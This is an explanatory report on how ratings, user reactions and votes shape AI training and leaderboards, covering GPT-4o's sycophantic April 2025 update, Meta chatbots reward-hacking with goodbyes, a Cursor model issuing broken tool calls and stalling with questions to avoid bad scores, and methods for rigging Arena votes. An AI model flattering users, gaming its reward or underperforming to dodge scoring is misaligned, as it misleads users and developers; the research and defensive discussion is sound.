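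To tell these apart, a developer can show raters the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of two answers, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these checks would reveal that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, because both might answer consistently.

The researchers tested their ideas on two public datasets. In PRISM, people from 75 countries scored replies in their own conversations with chatbots. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. PRISM included 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of those pairs.

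PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These differences are clear evidence of unstable ratings, but three pairs are too few to tell how common the problem is.

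The spectrum has weaker support. The researchers sorted 44 cases from PRISM into their categories and called 57% of them non-attitudes. But they had selected those cases because the scores disagreed, so the figure doesn't apply to ratings in general. They also found that every inconsistent rating of small talk, such as greetings, was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their definitions, because they used the type of content to decide the category.

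### Does filtering remove minority views?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 between the two means the ratings within a theme were as scattered as a random selection.

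They then simulated panels of five annotators, who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. On 18.6% of prompts, panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone. According to the appendix, the researchers selected consistent annotators by removing the half who were above the median for inconsistency, though their discussion describes this as removing only the most inconsistent people. The appendix also reports that 17 verdicts changed when panels included only the consistent half, and 11 when they included only the inconsistent half. Some of these prompts may have been close calls. The researchers don't report results for a randomly chosen half, which would have been a useful comparison.

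The annotators above the median were also more lenient, with harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing them makes the combined verdict stricter. That is an improvement if they were lenient because they had no real opinion, but not if leniency was their considered view.

The measure doesn't show which is true. Suppose an annotator thinks it is harmless to ask where a film star was born but very harmful to ask for a private person's home address. Their ratings within the privacy theme will vary widely, for a good reason. If they make similarly fine distinctions in every theme, their ratio will be close to 1 and the filter may remove them. The filter is more likely to keep an annotator who rates nearly every privacy question as harmful.

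Age, education, politics and other personal traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove any one social group. It could still remove a minority opinion held by people from many groups. A safer filter would remove only people who contradict themselves on repeated items, and developers could then check how many consistent but lenient annotators remained. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

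### When several answers are acceptable

A rater can also have a clear opinion that a forced choice does not record. For example, the question "When did Malaysia become independent?" could be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Hidden Consensus* to argue that choosing one winner can hide answers that most people would accept.

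In one study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to questions about topics such as religion, language and work. Three people judged each set of three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of 107 questions (79%), at least two answers had majority support. One question was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three people accepted the answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against a career. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the second one.

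The 79% figure mainly shows that participants accepted most answers. They accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in different approaches, but the paper includes only a few of them.

Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, so they proposed the effect on training but didn't measure it. An ordinary reward model wouldn't necessarily discard the runner-up, because two answers get equal scores if raters forced to choose between them split evenly. The risk is greater when 60% of people consistently prefer one of two acceptable answers, because training could then push the model towards giving that answer almost every time. A developer can reduce this risk by letting raters mark both answers as acceptable.

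### Conditions that affect many raters at once

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on raters' working conditions. Companies often hire raters through a few contractors. As a result, many share the same deadlines, pay and distressing material. The strain might lead them to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but does not measure this effect. In one of its illustrations, 20% of ratings come from people under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer. This raises the overall preference for that answer by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the 3-point increase.

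Shared conditions can also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between ratings within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This calculation is standard, but nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people spend their days looking at violent or abusive posts. Some preference work includes similar material, such as conversations about suicide. A company that records when each choice was made could test whether strain affects those choices by checking whether they change over a long shift, and whether this happens mostly after distressing conversations. It would have to make sure the questions and instructions hadn't changed at the same time.

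### Who votes and what they ask

Arena is open to anyone, and its FAQ mentions AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Its voters aren't a representative sample of people who use chatbots, and collecting more votes doesn't change that. The French data doesn't identify voters, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't tell whether a few very active people had cast many of the votes.

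Voters also write their own questions, so they influence which abilities the ranking measures. When Arena began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it noted that these chats included more coding, longer queries and harder questions. A model good at coding could gain points from this change without improving. Garbacea, Wang and Tan point out in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) that current benchmarks average preferences across all users, which may not help someone with unusual needs.

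Paid annotators differ too. Research that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review found that people's identities and beliefs affect which comments they label as toxic, and that language datasets match the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people better than those of others. Hiring a more varied group helps only if the developer tracks disagreements. In a survey of young Malaysians that Chua and colleagues cite, 49% supported special privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. The national figures don't show this division, and a developer who hired from only one of these groups would get a very different result.

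### Unequal access to Arena

Even if every vote were fair, companies could choose which scores the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Arena battles and 243 models. They found that a few companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

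Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. If a company tests 50 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 5 points, the highest score will be about 11 points too high on average. In its reply, Arena also estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new votes come in. Arena objected that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of variation. An 11-point advantage raises the expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to only 51.6%, but that can still change the order of closely matched models.

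Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to Arena's users. On some days, a single company's models appeared in up to 34% of battles, about ten times the highest rate for some smaller developers. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any company can submit as many versions as the site has room for. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, compared with the 8.8% it attributed to the study. Most of that disagreement comes from definitions. Singh and colleagues counted 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that anyone can download but whose makers keep other parts private, for a total of 38.6%.

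More data could help a company train a model specifically for Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. But it suggests that a developer can train for the kind of question Arena's users ask.

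Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of the company's models seemed to appear too rarely. Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

Under its April 2026 policy, Arena now publishes a list of retired models and labels a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Companies can still test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and strictly limit the number of versions tested at once, for example to three.

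New votes can correct a lucky score, but not a high score that a model gets because it was designed to suit Arena's voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version as a separate entry. But if a company releases the same customised model it tested, new voters with the same tastes will probably give it the same high score.

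## What does a model learn from its users' reactions?

Most people who use a chatbot never vote on Arena, but some press the thumb or heart buttons in the app. These reactions come from real conversations and cost the developer almost nothing to collect. A developer that trains a model to get more of them has to decide how much weight to give them.

### From a button press to a reward

Han and colleagues used a small language model to predict which answers would earn a heart. It reads up to ten turns of a conversation and the latest answer, and it acts as a reward model during training.

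Developers combine such a score with others, so the result depends heavily on the weights. In a simple version:

total reward = quality + *w* × predicted reaction

Suppose someone shares a business plan in which an arithmetic error makes a loss look like a profit. Answer A starts by pointing out the error. Answer B praises the plan and mentions the error in its last line.

| | Quality | Predicted reaction | Total if *w* = 0.1 | Total if *w* = 0.3 |
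|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 3 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Answer B | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

Training favours A when *w* is below about 0.17 and B when it is above, even though the answers and the users' tastes stay the same. B also overtakes A if *w* stays at 0.1 but the developer halves the weight on quality, which makes the totals 4.3 for A and 4.4 for B. User reactions can therefore gain influence even if nobody raises their weight.

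### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI believes something similar happened when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The new version did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any users see a model, and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers'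 impressions against the good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of user reaction that OpenAI had just added to training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. If flattery earns more thumbs-ups, it raises both the training reward and the test result. The testers' unease was vaguer, but it didn't depend on what users clicked.

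OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Feedback after launch exposed within days a problem that the earlier metrics hadn't shown. OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive, but the episode doesn't support ignoring users altogether.

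Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have caused the sycophancy on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that its changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of the company's two accounts describes a test that removed one change at a time to measure how much each contributed.

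In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more influence and let volunteers try some models before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good.

### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

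Han and colleagues show more clearly what user reactions do, because they trained three versions of Meta's chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to return. When the share of messages a user hearted on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Someone who already likes the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, so this doesn't show that better answers brought people back.

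To test the predictor, the researchers scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 user messages and compared the scores with live results. The average predicted chance of a heart had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the real heart rate, which showed that the predictor could compare ordinary chatbots. But Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, so the test did not show what would happen once training started to exploit the predictor.

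For the main experiment, the researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million messages for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
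| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in testing | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller increase in hearts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a better idea of the size of the losses. A score gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%.

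The predictor's average score rose by 18% at the lower weight and 33% at the higher one, so it still predicted hearts reasonably well. But hearts measured only part of what makes an answer good. The researchers found that the predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and that the most visible effect of training on it was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

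The predictor also penalised valid refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data made little difference, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The rise in violations suggests that this reward did not fully compensate.

Users often give a heart as a goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and tended to end conversations. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The higher-weight version sometimes said goodbye on every turn or overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without doing what the developer wanted.

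Han and colleagues thought the lower weight struck a healthy balance. For future work, they suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye could still earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not when they had just said hello.

### Why training can enlarge a small bias

An upvote can move a post up the page without changing its text. People do learn to write posts that win votes, but each of them has to notice what works. Training a model on predicted reactions automates that search. Meta's runs took about 10,000 steps, each with 128 examples and four candidate answers per example, or roughly five million answers in total. If a warm farewell slightly raises the predicted reaction, training will make it more common across the model's conversations.

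Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens mathematically. Suppose a user states something false, and all answers that agree with it get one reward while all answers that correct it get another. Under ideal training, their result simplifies to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β is how strongly training favors reward over keeping the model close to the original. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of about 0.2, and the original model agrees with the false claim in 20% of its answers.

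| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The raters' preference is 55% throughout, but strong training can turn it into near-constant agreement. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it agreed only 0.1% of the time, a training strength of 10 would raise that to just 0.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model has little room to become more sycophantic on questions where it is already confident of the answer.

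To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others, so optimisation can also amplify a preference for correction. The answers generated for scoring may not resemble those a model would normally write, because the researchers told it whether to agree or correct.

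Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the question rates the answer, because raters who share the question's mistake will think an answer that agrees with it is right. They haven't tested this, but thumbs and hearts do collect ratings from the person who asked. A paid annotator judging someone else's business plan has less reason to be offended by criticism of its numbers.

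Researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim, and have calculated the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They have not yet trained a model this way. A developer who wanted to do so would need software that reliably detects such agreement.

### How biased are the ratings to begin with?

A model should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI grader on three sets of human comparisons to check both whether the user's claim was sound and how far each answer endorsed it.

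In Chatbot Arena votes, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which paid workers compared answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from people in five countries. Many of the larger gaps involved claims the user was right about. The researchers argue that this weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

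That correction is fair, but the gaps could still do harm. Excluding ties, Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the example above. Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. These figures don't prove that agreement itself won the votes, because the two Arena answers usually came from different models and may have differed in other ways.

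*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude between late 2024 and late 2025. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Some people, for example, asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner. Users gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to conversations in general.

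Users gave lower ratings when there were signs that they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. But when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Someone who rates a conversation right after the AI gives them a message to send to their partner can't yet know how the partner will respond. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer, and each rating applies to a whole conversation rather than a single reply.

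Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement. Selecting the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not substantially change how often such answers appeared. The preference model therefore didn't show the strong bias towards them that raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might suggest, but it also did little to reduce them.

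Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony or played them down. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

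They also measured sycophancy in 14 finished models, using 3,298 messages designed to invite it. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, whereas placing a long, unrelated text there slightly reduced it. A chatbot that remembers its users can therefore become more sycophantic without further training on their reactions.

### What developers do with reactions now

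Meta has become more cautious about training on reactions, at least for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind those characters. They found predictors of user reactions "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over useful questions.
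- They tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite flattery is common.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can score well by recognising the activity instead of judging the answer.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction too much.

Trained annotators' choices now supply the main reward. The team also predicts whether a user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will continue the conversation, but uses these predictions only as extra scores for choosing which sample answers to train on. This limits how far training can optimize the model for user reactions, although Meta's overall goal is still to increase how often and how much people use these characters.

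Paid raters' preferences have also misled Meta. Its reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of real users' conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but in only 43.7% of internal test conversations. When users tried version 12, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

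OpenAI moved towards user reactions again in late 2025. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that Altman, the chief executive, asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He reportedly believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from its popularity. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the earlier increase in daily use a "'wow' bump".

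According to Schechner and colleagues, much of GPT-4o's appeal came from comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some staff had warned that overusing the choices could make the model unsafe. If this is right, the thumbs reward of April 2025 added to a system that already relied heavily on what users liked.

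Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its models on how programmers respond to their output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns user responses into rewards and releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company's autocomplete model learns from which suggestions people accept. Cursor reports that one version made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, which works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions with fewer interruptions.

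These signals track usefulness more closely than hearts do, but models learned to exploit them too. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model began making broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. It also began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbots, which were trained on hearts, had asked fewer questions because questions rarely earned hearts. In both cases, the number of questions depended on a quirk of the reward and not on whether the user's request was unclear.

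Cursor counted the broken requests as failures and changed the reward for edits. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is easier to catch when users are trying to get work done than in a simulation. That is probably true of a broken command, which a programmer notices at once. But a security flaw can stay in the code for months, and the edit counts as a success until someone finds the flaw.

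## How few organised people does it take to swing the result?

A brigade changes a result on purpose, whereas the users whose thumbs and hearts made GPT-4o and Meta's chatbot worse did so unintentionally. The number of people a brigade needs depends on its target. A group far too small to disrupt a whole platform can still bury one story or get one correction taken down.

### Burying stories and reporting rivals

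Digg was a link-sharing site where users voted stories up or "buried" them. A story normally had about 24 hours in the list of upcoming stories to reach the front page, but a buried story dropped off the list. A conservative group called the Digg Patriots used a private mailing list to tell its members which stories to vote on. In August 2010, after a year-long investigation, an anonymous blogger exposed the group on AlterNet, a liberal news site, and reported giving Digg about 2,000 of the group's emails.

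The blogger estimated that the group had at most about 29 active members on a good night. The number of people voting on each new story is a better comparison than Digg's 40,000 or so daily hits, which one critic used. If only 100 people vote on a story, 29 organised votes are a large share. The emails are good evidence that members coordinated, but weaker evidence that this changed the results, because many of the stories might have failed anyway.

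Fans on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, organise on a much larger scale. Zhao and Chen (2023), in *Let's report our rivals*, studied 230 "anti-smear" accounts, which fans run to protect a celebrity's image. The accounts publish lists of links to posts that criticise the celebrity. Followers report the posts, then comment on the list to confirm that they have done so. The average list had about eight links and 350 comments. From these figures, Zhao and Chen estimated that the accounts generated more than 70 million reports in their busiest month.

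They also estimated that up to 30 million posts and 15 million accounts became inaccessible in one month. These can't all be different posts, because each of the 230 accounts would have had to list more than 4,000 posts a day. The estimate probably counts reports, so one post with 350 reports counts 350 times. The figures also include posts that disappeared for other reasons, such as deletion by the author.

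Successful campaigns had slightly more participants on average than failed ones. The success rate also fell over the years, even as the number of reports rose. Weibo may have got better at ignoring mass reports. However, in July 2021 the researchers checked a random sample of links from every year, so posts from 2016 had had five years to disappear and recent ones only weeks.

Fan groups reward members who report often with higher rank and early access to tickets, and remove non-participants from their chat rooms. All seven fans whom Zhao and Chen interviewed no longer cared much about what they reported. One said, "I usually do not even look at what is in the anti-smear tasks". Such reports reflect loyalty to the group more than objections to the post.

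Even a very public campaign may not cause what follows it. On 29 February 2020, China blocked Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site. According to *Fan Leaders' Control on Xiao Zhan's Chinese Fan Community* (Wu, 2021), fans of the actor and singer Xiao Zhan had been openly organising mass reports, and users suspected them of causing the block. The fans say they reported only the fiction, not the site. Fanlore's *Blocking of AO3 in China* adds that new internet rules were due to take effect on 1 March and might have led to the block anyway.

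On Instagram and TikTok, the people affected often can't tell whether anyone reported them. *The assemblages of flagging and de-platforming against marginalised content creators* (Are, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people in five countries who believed they had lost posts or accounts because of malicious flags. A later survey, *Flagging as a silencing tool* (Are, 2024), describes the same uncertainty among users who lose content, while those who flag rarely learn whether it worked. The interviews are good evidence of the emotional and financial harm of losing an account, but they can't establish how often organised flagging causes such losses, since a platform might remove the same post after one flag, fifty flags or an automated scan.

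### When one Reddit community sends people to another

Reddit users often link to discussions in other communities, sometimes to criticise or mock them. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) examined 137,113 of these links between 36,000 communities, posted from January 2014 to April 2017, to see when they led users to join the linked discussions.

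Because some of those people might have joined the discussion anyway, the researchers paired each linked post with an unlinked one from the same community at about the same time. They counted comments from members of the linking community in the 12 hours before and after the link. On average, these comments rose to 8.8 times their earlier number on the linked posts and 1.6 times on the unlinked ones.

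Kumar and colleagues counted a link as a mobilisation if these comments grew by more than the usual factor of 1.6. By this measure, 22,075 links (16%) were mobilisations, and 1,809 of those mobilisations began with a hostile post. Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of the hostile mobilisations, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. Very active members usually posted the links, but the people who followed the links were much less active. Afterwards, members of the targeted communities tended to take part less.

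The paired posts make this much better evidence of an effect than the Digg or Weibo cases. The count of 1,809 is approximate, because the software that identified hostile posts matched human labels only 80% of the time. A discussion that went from one visiting comment to two would also count as a mobilisation. The study measured comments instead of votes, so it doesn't show how often visitors changed a post's score.

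### Five accounts and 84 tweets

Community Notes should be harder to brigade, because a note needs support from both sides to be published. But a group that wants a note taken down only has to break the agreement between them.

Indicator found five X accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. The group rated 97% of the corrective notes on these tweets unhelpful. It also wrote its own notes arguing that the tweets needed no correction, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

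The identical wording is the best evidence of coordination. The 97% figure is weaker evidence, because a sincere Conservative might also think nearly every correction of the party was unfair. It is unclear who was behind the accounts, and some of their objections were correct.

An unusually high share of the notes on these tweets disappeared, which suggests that the group had some success. However, Chuai and colleagues found that X withdrew 30% of all displayed notes, and that notes on political posts and verified accounts were especially likely to be withdrawn. The five accounts may also have picked notes that were already close to failing. Because X publishes its code and ratings, researchers can test the group's effect by rerunning the algorithm without the five accounts and counting how many notes stay up.

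Five accounts could plausibly be enough to swing the result, because a typical note has few ratings from people opposed to its writer. In the simplified version of X's formula, a note passes if the two sides' approval rates average more than 57%. Suppose ten people on each side rate a note, and eight on side A and four on side B find it helpful. The average is 60%, so X publishes it. If five more people on side B then rate it unhelpful, that side's approval falls from 40% to 27%, the average falls to 53%, and X takes the note down. If 100 people on each side had rated the note in the same proportions, the same five ratings would lower the average only to 59%, and the note would stay up.

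### Bad raters in a simulation

Truong and colleagues added bad raters to their simulation of X's algorithm to test how many it would take to break the system. At first, the raters did not coordinate. They rated unhelpful notes honestly but marked down any note that was good enough to publish.

When about 12% of raters misbehaved every time, the system published only unhelpful notes. When bad raters misbehaved only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

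X's filter is supposed to stop organised raters from swinging the outcome by excluding people whose ratings match the final result less than about two-thirds of the time. Suppose a bad rater marks 100 notes as poor, but 40 of them are good. If the system judges every note correctly, the rater matches it only 60% of the time, and the filter removes them. The filter removed most bad raters when they were fairly uncommon, but failed once they made up about 12% of the total.

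Now suppose there are enough bad raters to get ten of the good notes rejected. Each bad rater then matches the result on 70 notes and passes the filter. If those ten notes stay undecided instead, the filter ignores them, and each bad rater still just passes, with 60 matches out of 90 (66.7%). Bad raters who pass can then help defeat more good notes, while honest raters match the results less often and some may fail the filter.

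In a second test, bad raters coordinated to attack only the helpful notes with one political viewpoint. The algorithm began to suppress more of the targeted notes than the others when about 5% of raters were bad, and suppressed all the helpful ones at about 20%. The share of targeted notes it published fell from around 20% to around 1%.

Untargeted notes were almost unaffected because the bad raters judged them honestly. Those honest ratings matched the results, which helped the bad raters pass the filter. The attack may have needed more people than the uncoordinated one because honest raters also kept matching the results on these notes, so fewer honest raters failed the filter.

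The 20% figure assumes that honest raters are unpolarised and choose which notes to rate regardless of viewpoint. When they were polarised, or rated mainly their own side's notes or mainly the other side's, it took between 5% and 19% bad raters to suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes.

Of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's data from June 2025, 12% would be about 138,000 people. A real group might need fewer, because committed partisans can rate far more notes than average, while the simulated bad raters were no more active than anyone else. But it might also need more, because the simulation chose bad raters at random from both political sides and let them recognise every helpful note. Members of a real partisan group would mostly share a viewpoint, so X's algorithm would attribute more of their ratings to politics. The simulation also left out X's checks for coordinated accounts.

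### Rigged votes on Arena

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. In January 2025, two teams reported that software could often do this from the text alone, and estimated how many votes it would then take to change the ranking. Both teams used about 1.7 million past votes in an offline copy of the system, so their work didn't affect the real ranking.

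*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated an attacker who recognises the target model 95% of the time and votes only when it seems to be one of the models being compared. Moving a model one place up or down within the top five took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of the eight cases, and 1,236 and 3,125 in the other two. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom had fewer existing votes, and one of them rose four places with only 381 new ones.

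These vote counts leave out most of the work, because any one model appears in only a small share of battles. For example, casting the 557 votes that pushed the top model down to second place took about 35,000 questions to the site.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that uses every battle, including those without the model it promotes. Arena's formula estimates all the scores together, so a vote on two models can change the rank of a third. If model T is just behind model R, a vote against R in a battle with another model lowers R's score and may move T ahead.

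With this approach, a few hundred rigged votes could raise a model's rank, but bigger gains took many more. In an idealised test where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four places for an attacker who rigged only the target's own battles. Min and colleagues count a vote in every battle, so their few hundred votes are comparable to the other team's 35,000 questions, not its 557 votes.

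Rigged votes move a new model's score more than an established one's. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model can join the ranking after as few as 1,000 votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally good opponents, 50 rigged wins would raise its score by about 17 points. The same 50 wins would add less than one point to the score of a model with 20,000 votes. Later honest votes would gradually shrink the new model's gain.

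When the leading models are nearly tied, a very small change in the votes can reorder them, even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, carefully chosen, could change the top of the ranking. Such a swap can matter for publicity, but it is weak evidence of a difference in quality, because a one-point lead means an expected win rate of just 50.1%.

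### Arena's defences

The Google and university researchers told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. Arena already blocked bots, limited how often people could use the site and looked for suspicious voting. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test that separates people from bots. The researchers estimated that an attack on a site with no defences would cost about $440, but Arena had always had some. Defences raise that cost by forcing an attacker to maintain many accounts, but a rich attacker could still pay real people to vote. At the time, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking.

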